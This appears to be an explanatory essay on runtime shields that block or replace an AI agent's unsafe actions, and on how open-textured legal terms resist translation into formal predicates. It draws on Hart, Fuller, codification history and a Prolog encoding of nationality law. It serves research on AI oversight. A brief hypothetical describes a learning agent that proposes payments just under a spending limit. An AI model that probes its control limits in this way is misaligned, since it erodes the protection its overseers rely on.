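# Turning open-textured legal norms into runtime shields for AI agents

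## Runtime shields and the open texture of legal language

A runtime shield is software that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the action takes effect, then allows, blocks or replaces it. It compares the action with a formal specification, which is a set of requirements written in a logical language that leaves nothing to interpretation. Computer scientists first built shields for requirements about quantities that a machine can measure, such as the water level in a tank. Law is an obvious further source of requirements, because legal norms already govern what agents do when they make payments, drive cars or help to select military targets. But those norms often depend on words like "reasonable", "feasible" or "excessive", and nobody has settled in advance how such words apply to every new case. Philosophers of language and legal theorists call this feature of general terms open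 texture. For a shield to enforce a legal norm, someone has to replace the norm's words with conditions that a computer can evaluate, and open texture limits how faithful the replacement can be.

Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, programs that keep responding to inputs from their surroundings. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns through trial, error and reward which actions serve its goal. Some of the actions it tries while learning may be dangerous. The construction makes only mild assumptions about the agent's inputs and outputs and none about its inner workings, so in principle a shield can also surround an agent that runs on a language model.

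### One payment, step by step

Suppose a company lets a software agent pay its suppliers under three rules. The agent may not pay more than €5,000 at once without a manager's signature. The account must hold €40,000 on the last day of the month to cover wages. The agent may buy only what the business needs. On 27 June the account holds €46,000, and the agent proposes to pay €4,800 for office chairs.

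The shield first collects the facts that bear on the rules: the amount, the payee, the category on the invoice, the date, the balance, and a rent of €3,000 that the landlord will debit on the 29th. From these facts it computes predicates, which are formal conditions that are true or false of the proposed payment. "Exceeds €5,000" is false, and "is a business need" is true, but only because someone at the company once put office furniture on a list of permitted purchases. To check the wage rule, the shield has to look beyond the day of the payment. The payment breaks no rule on 27 June, when it would leave €41,200 in the account, but two days later the rent would reduce the balance to €38,200. The company would then be unable to pay its wages unless a customer paid in time. The shield can't assume that one will, so it classifies the payment as unsafe.

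The shield can then block the payment, leaving the invoice unpaid for now, or replace it with another, such as a first instalment of €2,400, which leaves €40,600 after the rent. If the agent had proposed €2,900, the shield would have let the payment through unchanged.

Unlike a shield, a runtime monitor observes behaviour and reports violations without necessarily preventing them. A monitor for the wage rule would raise its alarm on 30 June, when the money was already gone. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff: to keep it from going over, something has to slow it down long before any instrument could detect a fall.

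Shields can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call these designs pre-shielding and post-shielding. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. On 27 June the list would contain any permitted purchase of up to €3,000. A post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe. Pre-shielding requires an agent that can take such a list as input. Post-shielding works even with an agent that has finished learning and has no information that a shield exists, but the shield then chooses some of the actions. In the simplest version of Alshiekh and colleagues' design, the substitute is an arbitrary safe action that the designer fixes beforehand. In another version they describe, the agent ranks actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe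 one. Where the specification represents a legal norm, replacing an action needs more care than blocking it, because the substitute must also be lawful.

### A set of allowed actions for each history

Let *O* be the set of possible observations and *A* the set of possible actions. A history *h* is the sequence of observations and actions so far. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) defines a pre-shield as a function *S* that maps each history *h* and new observation *o* to a set of allowed actions, *S*(*h*, *o*) ⊆ *A*. A post-shield also takes the proposed action *a* as input and returns either *a* or a substitute action. Both shields use the history because many requirements depend on past events. For example, whether another payment is acceptable may depend on how much the agent has already spent.

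Alshiekh and colleagues compute the set of allowed actions from two finite-state machines. One represents the specification, which must be a safety property, meaning that every violation can be recognized at some finite point in a run of the system. The other is an abstraction of the environment, a coarse model of how the world may respond to each action. Together the machines define a game between the agent and its environment, which the agent loses if the specification is ever violated. The algorithm works backwards from the states that violate the specification, repeatedly adding every state from which the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does, until none are left to add. The remaining states form the winning region. An action is allowed if it is certain to keep the game inside that region.

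Their example is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Users draw off between 0 and 1 litres per second. The valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The algorithm uses these conditions to derive a shield that forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with nobody drawing water would fill the tank. The 93-litre limit, which is not written in the specification, follows from the requirement and the model together, just as the €3,000 ceiling followed from the wage rule and the calendar of debits.

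A shield should prevent violations and otherwise leave the agent alone, and Cano Córdoba defines both requirements precisely. A shield is correct if every course of events that a shielded agent can produce belongs to a specified set of acceptable ones. Neither requirement is enough alone, since a shield could be correct by replacing all the agent's proposals with those of another agent known to behave acceptably, and could avoid interfering by approving everything. The useful shield is the minimally correct one, which is correct and interferes only where every other correct shield would also interfere. Cano Córdoba proves that if a minimally correct pre-shield exists, it is unique.

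### What the guarantee depends on

These strong results are all relative to the specification *L*. If *L* misstates the norm, the shield will still be unique and minimally interfering, but it will enforce the wrong norm. If a company meant "wages and taxes" but wrote "wages", the guarantee covers only wages.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the environment. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, the agent wins if the environment makes a move that the model rules out, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. If the model contains only one landlord and a second debits the account on 29 June, the shield can approve a payment that leaves the staff unpaid, even though the proof is correct. The shield can also be too cautious, because it disables an action whenever some environment consistent with the model could turn it into a violation, even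 if the actual environment never would.

A shield also depends on the truth of its predicates. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of any state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. In one of their demonstrations, a simulated drone learns to deliver packages on a grid while a second drone tries to ram it. Over five training runs, the shielded learner never collided with anything, while the unshielded learner committed many violations before it learned to avoid them. This is good evidence that shielding works once the labels are right, but it doesn't test whether a system can get them right, because the programmer decides which squares on the grid are buildings.

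A predicate that stands for a legal term can be wrong in two ways. The sensor or database behind it may supply false data, or the data may be accurate but the predicate's definition may not match the legal term. The list of permitted purchases is an example of the second problem. It records someone's past opinion about what the business needs, and the shield applies it as if it were the meaning of the rule.

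### Waismann's cat

The classic reason why a better list would not be enough comes from "Verifiability", a 1945 paper by the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle. The paper argues against the doctrine that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes the central passages. Suppose a speaker says there is a cat next door, then goes there, sees the animal, strokes it and hears it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" does not settle whether this was a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of some new species. Waismann argues that the same can happen to a term as exact as "gold", if a substance passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation. He concludes that most empirical concepts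 are "not delimited in all possible directions".

One can always add another detail to a description of a thing, and the definition of a term might not have anticipated that detail. A longer definition therefore closes some gaps but not all of them. Shapiro and Roberts say that a predicate *P* has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of *P* nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether *P* holds of *a*. Established use includes every attempt so far to stipulate what *P* means.

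They also suggest that words carry assumptions about what normally happens, and that open texture often comes to light when one of these assumptions fails. They take the example of "mother" from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The word caused little difficulty while the same woman normally produced the egg, carried the child and raised it. When medical technology separated these roles, the old usage did not determine which of them made someone the mother. Speakers can repair such a gap by making a decision once the new case has appeared. They can settle the case one way or the other, let the word acquire two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

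A well-known objection draws on the view, held by many philosophers, that words for natural kinds refer to divisions that exist in nature whether or not anyone has described them. If "gold" means whatever has gold's atomic structure, then science can discover whether an odd substance is gold, and nobody has to decide. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on the metaphysics behind this view. But even if the objection succeeds for gold, it offers little help with law, because "vehicle" and "business need" sort things according to human purposes, and science can't discover where those categories end.

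### Hart's park and Fuller's truck

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the problem into law in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), with what has become the standard example. A rule forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. It plainly excludes automobiles, but it is unclear whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argues that people couldn't communicate rules at all unless general words had some standard instances about which nobody is in doubt. These make up the core of settled meaning. Around it lies a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instance and lack others. Deduction alone can't settle these cases. Logic can derive a conclusion once someone has classified the roller skates, but, in Hart's words, "Logic is silent on how to classify particulars", so somebody has to take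 responsibility for the classification.

Hart goes on to describe a bad way of doing it, and the description reads today like a specification for a predicate. A judge thinks of a standard car, picks out three of its features, and treats them as necessary and sufficient everywhere:

*vehicle*(*x*) = *x* is normally used on land, and *x* can carry a person, and *x* can propel itself.

The test keeps out an electric toy car and lets in bicycles. Hart faults the judge for choosing the three features without regard to the rule's purpose, not for using too much logic, since the derivation is as logical as any other. He accepts that giving a word a fixed, ordinary meaning can be a deliberate policy. Some judges think it fairer, in a criminal statute, to use the meaning an ordinary person would think of first, even if this sets back other aims. So a rigid predicate is not always a mistake, because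 someone may have deliberately chosen predictability over a closer fit with the rule's purpose.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart adopted Waismann's phrase "open texture" and applied it to law. Whether he meant the same thing by it is disputed. Thornton (2023) argues in *Closing In on Open Texture* that he did not. On this reading, Waismann was concerned with the possibility of doubt that remains in any empirical concept, and Hart with something closer to the everyday vagueness of legal rules. Roller skates existed in 1958, so a careful drafter could have listed them and decided whether the rule covered them. The cat that returns from the dead represents cases that nobody has listed. More work at the design stage will shrink Hart's penumbra, but it is not guaranteed to remove the gaps Waismann described. A running shield is in the same position when it meets an undecided case of either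 kind.

Lon Fuller (1958) answered Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* with *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, which disputes Hart's account of the core. Fuller asks whether the rule would forbid local patriots from mounting a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck passes Hart's three-feature test. Fuller argues that the automobile seemed an easy case only because any plausible purpose of the rule, whether keeping the park quiet or protecting people on foot, would exclude it. Readers apply the purpose so quickly that they don't notice doing it.

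Fuller's other example is even harder for a shield to handle. A statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. One man, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, is sitting upright and snoring gently. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Whether someone is asleep is about as measurable as a legal condition can be, yet a court that relied on a perfect sleep sensor would convict the passenger and release the man with the pillow. Fuller asks whether a judge who did the reverse would be unfaithful to the law, and he clearly expects the answer to be no.

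*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes Fuller as believing that Hart located the core in the ordinary meaning of individual words. Hart may not have held so crude a view, since he asked whether things are vehicles "for the purpose of the rule". A shield, however, is as crude as the position Fuller had in mind, because it evaluates a predicate the same way in every context unless someone has built the context into the definition. Fuller's objection may therefore apply more strongly to shields than to Hart.

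Fuller's memorial truck also illustrates a more troublesome kind of error. Roller skates are at least recognizably doubtful, and a designer might refer doubtful cases to a person. But the truck meets all three conditions, so the shield blocks the memorial with no sign that anything is wrong. An exception for memorials fixes this particular case, once somebody has thought of it. Fuller accepts that many cases are plain, such as the noisy automobile that must stay out, but he denies that the words alone make them plain. If he is right, a predicate is reliable only in circumstances like those its author had in mind, and someone has to notice when circumstances have changed.

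### Other kinds of doubt

Several other difficulties resemble open texture and have different remedies. The payment agent can supply an example of each.

An expression is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. If a company with offices in Boston and Toronto limits payments to "5,000 dollars", the limit might be in American or Canadian currency. Each reading is definite, and the person who wrote the rule can normally say which one they meant.

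"Large payment" is hard to apply because it is vague in degree. A payment of €50 is not large and one of €500,000 is, but there is no obvious point in between at which payments become large. Waismann, whose examples were "heap" and "pink", thought that more accurate rules could remedy this kind of vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts illustrate the remedy by stipulating that a man is tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. The company did the same with its €5,000 limit. The figure is somewhat arbitrary and may fit the reason for the rule badly, but it determines whether any given payment is large.

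Ignorance of the facts is a different problem. Everyone knows what "belongs to the supplier" means, but the shield may have no way to tell whether a bank account belongs to the supplier or to a fraudster who has copied the supplier's letterhead. Engineers have good tools for this. Cano Córdoba computes shields that allow for the worst-case delay when observations arrive late. Koenighofer and colleagues describe probabilistic shields, which count an action as safe if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps is at most some threshold ε, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. They tested this on a simulated drone that gusts of wind could push off course with 5% probability. The drone flew all the way round a building when ε was zero, but when ε was 0.03 or 0.05 it used the passage between the buildings and kept only a little further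 from the walls.

Now suppose the agent settles an invoice by transferring prepaid computing credits to the supplier's software agent. It is unclear whether this counts as a "payment" subject to the €5,000 limit, because whoever wrote the rule assumed that paying means moving money out of a bank account. This kind of uncertainty is called open texture. Every fact about the transfer is known, so more evidence won't settle the question. A threshold like ε won't either, because there is no hidden state of the world, such as the next gust of wind, to assign a probability to. One could estimate how an auditor or a judge would classify the transfer, and the estimate might be useful, but it would be a forecast of a decision that nobody has made yet.

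### A verdict before the meaning is settled

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, raises all these kinds of doubt. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Whether a man on a roof is carrying a rifle or a pipe is a question of fact. How much harm is "excessive" is at least partly a question of degree. It might remain unclear whether a civilian who repairs a militia's software from home is taking a direct part in hostilities, even if every fact about that civilian were known.

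When a court decides whether an open-textured word covers a new kind of case, it hears argument, usually long after the event, and its ruling can settle the word's meaning for later cases. A shield has to allow or block an action before it takes effect, and neither verdict is neutral. Blocking all unsettled cases treats them as forbidden, while allowing them treats them as lawful. Whoever configures the shield therefore fills the gap in the norm, perhaps years before a judge considers the point. This leaves open what a shield should do in unsettled cases and who has the authority to choose.

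## Rules, standards and earlier attempts to make law apply without interpretation

Anyone who drafts a law must choose how much of it to settle in advance. A rule, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, specifies the facts that trigger it before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive with care, leaves most of its content to whoever applies it later. A shield's conditions must be set before the agent acts, so a designer who wants to enforce a standard has to turn it into a rule. Legal economists have studied when it is worth replacing a standard with a rule. Rulers and legislatures have also tried something similar for whole legal systems, usually because they distrusted judges.

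### When a rule is worth its cost

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares what rules and standards cost and when those costs arise. A rule costs more to write because someone has to determine beforehand which conduct is acceptable, while a standard costs more to apply because people have to work out what it requires before they act and a court has to do so again afterwards. The lawmaker pays for writing a rule once, but the cost of applying a standard recurs with every case, so rules do best where similar cases come up often.

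Take the company whose software agent may buy only what the business needs. Suppose a manager reviews each purchase, which uses €15 of the manager's time. The manager is wrong once in 200 purchases and a mistake costs €200 on average, which adds €1. Alternatively, the company spends €6,000 on a detailed list of permitted purchases, and a shield checks each proposal against it for 10 cents. If the purchases are much alike, the list might be wrong 2% of the time, so errors add €4. Each purchase then costs €4.10 instead of €16, and the list pays for itself after

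6,000 / (16 − 4.10) ≈ 504 purchases.

If the purchases vary a lot, the list might be wrong 8% of the time. Errors then add €16, and the list never pays for itself, however many purchases the agent makes.

| Purchases | Manager's review | List, similar purchases | List, varied purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €1,600 | €6,410 | €7,610 |
| 500 | €8,000 | €8,050 | €14,050 |
| 2,000 | €32,000 | €14,200 | €38,200 |

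These figures are invented, but they suggest what to expect of shields. Software makes a rule almost free to apply, and agents act far more often than people do, so there will be strong pressure to write rules even for norms that lawmakers left as standards. Whether this is wise depends mostly on the error rate, which nobody knows when they write the list. A large number of actions doesn't justify a rule by itself. An army may carry out thousands of strikes, but if each differs in legally important ways, the army has the same problem as the company with varied purchases, except that its errors kill people.

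Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates two choices that are easy to confuse: how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of conduct, and whether someone supplies that detail before people act or afterwards. If a designer adds forty conditions to the definition of "business need", the result is a more complicated rule rather than a standard, because a person applying a standard can still take account of a fact that nobody listed.

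Turning a standard into a rule also removes uncertainty that may encourage compliance. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) models states that sometimes choose not to enforce their laws. When a state leaves a rule unenforced, people learn fairly clearly how far they can break it. Under a standard they learn this less clearly, and may go on complying even though the state lacks the means to enforce it. A purchasing agent that learns from experience can learn exactly where a €5,000 limit is, and the limit itself does not discourage it from proposing €4,999.

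### Covering too much and too little

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer analysed the typical errors of rules. A rule rests on a generalization about what will serve its purpose. It is over-inclusive if it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that its purpose gives reason to cover. For example, a restaurant's ban on dogs, meant to spare guests annoyance, is over-inclusive because it excludes a quiet, well-trained dog, and under-inclusive because it doesn't exclude a bear.

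The company's €5,000 limit, which is meant to prevent large unsupervised spending, leads to both kinds of error. It holds up a €5,200 insurance premium that the board agreed to a year ago, and it lets through three €4,900 invoices from the same supplier in one week.

Schauer doesn't conclude that officials should ignore a rule whenever it misfires. If they did, they would be applying its purpose directly and the rule would make no difference. Rule-makers use rules partly to take decisions away from people whose judgement they don't trust, and they accept some bad results in exchange. This is probably the best general argument for shields, which people build because they don't trust the agent inside. But it only supports keeping the decision from the agent, and doesn't show that the person who wrote the predicate foresaw the case.

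### A command for every situation

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett (2015) predict that technology will make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. They expect lawmakers to enact complex goals, which machines will translate into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios", called micro-directives. A driver who now has a duty to take care would instead receive a speed limit calculated for the car, the road and the current weather. If such a catalogue existed, it would be close to an ideal specification for a shield, because each command would be as definite as a rule and would fit its circumstances as closely as a standard.

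Someone still has to set the goal in enough detail for a machine to use it. Suppose a model predicts that raising the limit on a certain road from 50 to 60 km/h would save each driver one minute and cause one more serious injury in every million trips. The higher limit would then save about 16,700 hours of driving for each additional injury. More data about the road won't show whether that trade-off is acceptable. A person has to decide how much saved time justifies an injury, and every command in the catalogue will depend on that decision. Casey and Niblett sensibly assign the goals to lawmakers. However, legislators often write "reasonable" because they couldn't agree on such a trade-off, and better prediction won't help them agree.

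A designer could try to avoid the problem by training a model to predict what courts would decide. Suppose courts have judged ten closely similar manoeuvres, six as careful and four as careless. The model might put the probability of "careful" at 60%. This fairly describes the courts' disagreement, but it isn't a reason to prefer either answer. One of the four "careless" rulings may be the most recent, or the only one from an appeal court. If the designer converts 60% into "allowed", the majority view binds every driver, although no court with the authority to settle the question has done so. The disagreement may then last indefinitely, because drivers who obey the directives give courts few occasions to reconsider them.

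Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* presents the rival argument that cheaper computation favours standards. The main disadvantage of a standard is that people can't be sure how it will apply, and better legal search and prediction reduce that uncertainty. On this view, lawmakers could leave "reasonable care" in the statute book and let people consult a good prediction of what it requires. A shield built this way would estimate a ruling each time instead of consulting a fixed catalogue. It would adapt better as courts changed their positions, but it would depend just as heavily on courts having already settled what the standard requires.

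### Equity and the emperor's monopoly

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* gives a classic explanation of why general laws sometimes produce the wrong result. He observes that law is always general, while on some matters no general statement can be right in every case. The legislator goes by the usual case, knowing that this will sometimes produce a mistake, and Aristotle attributes the mistake to the subject matter rather than the legislator. He thinks a judge should then decide as the legislator would have done if present, and he calls this correction equity. His *Rhetoric* gives the example of a written law that forbids wounding with iron. A man who happens to be wearing a ring hits someone. His act meets the terms of the law, though in Aristotle's view he hasn't committed that wrong. The legislator might try to specify the size and kind of iron, but a lifetime would be too short to list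 them all.

Aristotle thought equity necessary, but his *Rhetoric* also recommends that laws define as much as possible and leave little to judges. He reasoned that legislators have time to reflect, while judges decide quickly and may be swayed by friendship or hatred.

The Roman emperor Justinian wanted to keep that correction for himself. In 533 he gave legal force to the Digest, a huge selection from the writings of earlier Roman jurists, and banned commentaries on it. He allowed literal translations into Greek and brief aids such as cross-references, and threatened other commentators with the penalties for forgery. Judges had to refer ambiguities to the emperor, who alone could make and interpret laws. Yet in the same decree he conceded that nature keeps producing new forms and that no human law can last forever.

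Justinian later issued well over a hundred new laws himself. Law teachers produced explanatory works during his lifetime, though historians disagree about how much he had meant to forbid. The ban had no practical effect in medieval Italy, where scholars revived the study of the Digest. By the middle of the thirteenth century, the Bologna jurist Accursius had compiled about 96,000 notes on Justinian's texts. Readers living seven centuries after the authors couldn't have used the books without explanation.

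### Nineteen thousand paragraphs

Prussia made the most thorough attempt to settle legal questions in advance. The reference publisher EBSCO reports that in April 1780 Frederick the Great ordered a code in German that an ordinary subject could understand. The drafters consulted merchants from Hamburg and Lübeck about commercial law, published a draft, and invited comments from experts and the general public, according to *Allgemeines Landrecht für die Preußischen Staaten (ALR)* in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law. The final version of 1794 had some 19,000 paragraphs, according to the online source collection German History in Documents and Images.

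The code also limited how judges could interpret those paragraphs. Under § 46, which appears in German History in Documents and Images' *Allgemeines Landrecht für die Preußischen Staaten*, a judge could give a law only the meaning that was clear from its words and context, or from its nearest undoubted reason. Under § 47, a judge who found the meaning doubtful had to report the doubt to a law commission, without naming the parties. Another provision required judges to disregard earlier court decisions and the opinions of legal scholars. The drafters didn't claim that the code was complete, and a judge who found no applicable law could decide the case from the code's general principles and its provisions for similar cases.

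The code lasted much better than its restrictions on judges' interpretation. The commission had to issue volumes of supplementary rules, and courts inevitably followed their predecessors' decisions. In 1798 the king ended the duty to refer doubts, so judges again had to resolve them. The code remained influential until Germany's Civil Code replaced it a century later. Prussia's experience therefore counts against the belief that enough detail will remove the need for interpretation, but it doesn't discredit detailed written rules.

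### Asking the legislature

French revolutionaries had a more specific grievance, that high courts under the monarchy had obstructed royal laws and issued general regulations of their own. In 1790 the National Assembly set out to confine judges to applying the law. *Discussion de l'article 12 du nouveau projet sur l'ordre judiciaire* (Barnave, Bouchotte and colleagues) records the debate of 5 July. Pierre Louis Prieur, a deputy, wanted to prohibit judges from interpreting a law, extending it from one case to another, or ruling on a case it didn't foresee. He argued that a judgment on facts no law covers is itself a law. Dominique Garat replied that this assumed perfect legislation, which France didn't have and wouldn't get, and that judging only the cases the law had foreseen would paralyse justice.

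The Assembly adopted a milder text. Courts could not make regulations, but they were to address the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one. Historians call this the *référé législatif*, or legislative referral. Many courts used it freely. In their *Preliminary Address on the First Draft of the Civil Code*, presented in 1801, Portalis, Tronchet and colleagues complained that courts had been sending litigants to the legislature every time they lacked a law or found one obscure. The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for ordinary cases, treated this as a denial of justice.

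A compulsory form of referral lasted longer. The Court of Cassation could quash a judgment for misreading the law, but another court then had to decide the case and might read the law the same way as the first. Under an Act of 1790, if a third court agreed with the first two after two quashings, the question went to the legislature. Belgium adopted a similar system in 1832, suspending the case after a second quashing until parliament passed an interpretative law. A government memorandum of 1844, reproduced in the Chambre des Représentants' *Modifications à la loi du 4 août 1832*, reports that parliament had passed one such law in twelve years. Some questions had come to a complete standstill because the three branches of the legislature had to agree on a point that had already divided the courts. The State could also be a party to the dispute that its legislature was supposed to resolve.

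France had meanwhile tried letting the last lower court to hear a case overrule the Court of Cassation, but gave that up after nine years. The *Loi relative à l'autorité des arrêts rendus par la Cour de cassation* of 1837 required lower courts to follow the Court of Cassation's reading once it had quashed a second decision in the same case. The Belgian government proposed the same solution in 1844 and again in 1863. Both countries had started from the principle that only the legislature may interpret legislation, but concluded that a court should have the last word in ordinary disputes.

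### A duty to decide

Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis and the other drafters of the French Civil Code had reached a similar conclusion much earlier. They wrote that "Foreseeing all is a goal impossible to attain", and that thousands of unexpected questions arise as soon as a code is finished. They also thought it unfair to refer such questions to the legislature in the middle of a lawsuit. The legislature would be making law retroactively for two particular people, under pressure from those with influence over it, and nobody could appeal its decision to a higher court, as they could a judge's.

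Article 4 of the Code, which is still in force, put this into law. Under the official text reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023), a judge who refuses to decide on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient may be prosecuted for denial of justice. Ricou (2015), in *Le silence au service de la production juridictionnelle du droit*, argues that the article gives French judges considerable power to create norms, since every legal system has gaps and the duty to decide forces judges to fill them. The Code thus made gap-filling part of judges' job within fifteen years of an assembly that wanted them to be mere mouthpieces of the law.

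Portalis and colleagues limited the argument to civil law, where a judge has to settle a dispute between two people. In criminal law they wanted precise statutes and no judge-made additions, because the State has no case if no statute forbids the act. Designers of shields could use this distinction, since a shield, like a judge under Article 4, has to give a verdict. The absence of a rule against an act is a good reason not to punish a citizen, but it is a much weaker reason to let a machine do something nobody has considered.

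### Deduction from concepts

Some nineteenth-century German jurists hoped to fill gaps in the law without legislation or discretion. Georg Friedrich Puchta arranged legal concepts like a family tree. A jurist could trace a particular right up to more general concepts, then work back down to rules that no legislator had written. Critics later named this approach conceptual jurisprudence, usually as an insult, though some recent historians think the critics caricatured it.

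The most effective critic, Rudolf von Jhering, was a former practitioner. In 1844 he had defended the conclusion, drawn from Roman law, that a seller who sells the same thing to two buyers may collect the price from both if it perishes by accident before delivery. The logic is sound, because each buyer bears the risk of accidental loss from the moment of his contract. But at the end of 1858 Jhering had to advise on a real double sale, of a ship that had since sunk, and found that he couldn't accept his earlier conclusion. He spent much of his later career arguing that jurists should interpret legal concepts in light of the purposes and interests they serve. He also mocked his former allies by imagining a heaven where legal concepts existed apart from real life.

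The conceptual jurists reasonably held that concepts with the same meaning throughout a legal system make its results more predictable and help jurists notice contradictions. A shield designer wants the same benefits from a formal vocabulary. But Jhering discovered that checking every step of a derivation won't reveal whether its premises were meant for the case at hand, and he noticed this only because he had to put his name to the outcome.

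### What judges could do that a shield can't

In each of these episodes, someone tried to settle all questions of interpretation before cases arose, and the remaining questions went to the emperor, the law commission or the legislature. Shield design similarly leaves interpretation to whoever writes the predicates, and later to whoever answers the complaints.

But people applied all these codes and could depart from them. During the 1790 debate Emmanuel Fréteau, another deputy, mentioned a law of 1534 that extended the punishment of breaking on the wheel to thieves in certain cases, and even to women. No later edict had softened it. Judges had used interpretation to avoid applying it, and Fréteau warned that without this freedom the Assembly would have to revise two thirds of the criminal law. Strict codes probably looked more workable than they were because judges quietly corrected them.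 A runtime shield, by contrast, keeps applying an outdated predicate until somebody changes the specification.

COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, argues in its *Conclusions* that norms nobody can contest before a court are not legal norms but discipline, management or administration. On this view, a shield that enforces a translated statute replaces the law with something else, however good the translation. This seems too strong if the shield only restrains a company's own software, since the company can switch it off and a court can still hear any claim about the result. The view is more persuasive when the shield affects an outsider, such as a supplier whose payment it refuses, because the outsider may never learn which predicate caused the refusal.

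In other respects shields have better prospects than codes did. A code has to cover marriage, inheritance and murder, whereas a shield can cover just one company's purchases, where cases repeat and Kaplow's analysis therefore favours rules. Some of the old schemes also failed for reasons that needn't apply to software. The Belgian parliament took years to answer a question, but a company that writes its own purchasing rules can answer one and correct the specification the same day. This requires that whoever wrote the norm be available to answer. The states that adopted the modern treaty rule on proportionality in 1977 aren't, so anyone who encodes that rule has to interpret it without them.

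## Translating the text of a norm into predicates

Encoding a norm means turning its text into conditions that a program can evaluate. The encoder chooses a provision, separates its conditions from its exceptions and names each condition. The encoder also decides which conditions to define further and which to leave as questions for someone to answer when a case comes up, then tests the result. The best-documented example is forty years old and concerns nationality law. It is still useful because people who now write rules for robots, or have language models write them, go through the same steps.

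### A program for British nationality

In the summer of 1983, computer scientists at Imperial College London translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language based on formal logic. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) explains that they chose this Act because it consists largely of definitions, it is fairly self-contained, and no court had yet interpreted it.

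This choice made every later step easier. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) defends a similar restriction in general terms, arguing that formalizing a law makes sense only in well-delimited areas where the ambiguities can be removed and removing them is desirable. Many people who encode legislation go further and assume that only "prescriptive" provisions are suitable. A contributor to Law School Policy Review's *LSPR's Blog Symposium on “Rules as Code”* (2025) asks whether this assumption rules out provisions that use the word "may".

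Under section 1(1) of the Act, a child born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. With *x* for the child and *y* for a date, an early version of the rule amounts to this:

*citizen*(*x*) if *bornInUK*(*x*) and *birthDate*(*x*, *y*) and *y* ≥ 1 January 1983 and *qualifyingParent*(*x*, *y*).

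Two more rules define *qualifyingParent*, one for a parent who is a citizen and one for a parent who is settled. The translators kept replacing each predicate with simpler ones until the Act had no further definitions. Section 50 defines "settled", for example, so that predicate became more rules. Where the definitions run out, the program asks the user for simple facts such as a date of birth. An expert, or another program that encodes the Immigration Act 1971, determines whether someone had the right of abode under that Act.

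The Act does not define "good character", and the translators didn't try to. They let the program assume that the condition holds and attach it to the answer: Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character. As COHUBICOL observes, this keeps the vague concept out of the encoded rules. It works well when an official is using the program and can form a view of Peter. A shield has to allow or block an action, so it can't use a conditional answer until a person, a database, a language model or the agent itself supplies the missing fact. If a purchasing agent may decide whether its own purchases meet a business need, the shield gives the company little protection.

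The translators had to revise their early rules as they worked through later provisions of the Act. Section 1(3) lets some children who are not citizens under the earlier subsections register as citizens, so the program had to record the subsection under which each person became a citizen, and the date. Under section 50, a man was the father only of his legitimate children, but under section 47 a child could become legitimate when the parents married later. "Is a parent of" therefore had to become "is a parent of on a given date", and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. Sergot and colleagues compare their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. One can prove what follows from axioms, but there is no comparably rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves, and the same is true of a shield's specification.

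### Two errors in one subsection

Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". This was hard to translate because Prolog treats a statement as false whenever it cannot prove it. If nobody knows who the parents are, Prolog can't prove that either of them qualifies, so it treats both claims as false. The program would then take the contrary as shown and refuse citizenship to the children the subsection was written for. Sergot and colleagues therefore had the program ask the user about the parents' status, but only after someone had identified both parents.

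If the mistake had survived, it would have been a misstatement, because the code would have contradicted the text and anyone comparing the two could have pointed to the contradiction.

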